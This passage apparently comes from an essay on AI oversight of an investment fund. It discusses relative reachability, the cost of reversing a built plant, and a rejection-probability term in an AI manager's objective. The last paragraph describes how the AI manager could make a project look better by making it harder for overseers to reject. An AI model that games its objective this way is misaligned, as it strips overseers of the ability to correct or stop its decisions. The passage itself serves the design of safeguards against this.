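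Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that relative reachability can include how long it takes to reach a state but not what it costs, which is probably the most important gap for a fund. A fund can nearly always demolish a plant and clear the site, so the plant might count as reversible under the formula even though undoing it would lose 130 billion.

Designers could include that cost in the AI manager's objective. With a 20 percent chance of rejection, the AI manager would then choose the standard plant over the specialised one, because the standard plant is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 11 percent.

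The overseers would have to set the 20 percent figure themselves and apply it to every project, including those they could never afford to stop. If the AI manager could use its own estimate instead, it could make a project look better by making it harder to reject. The overseers would also need an independent estimate of the reversal cost, as they do for the cap.
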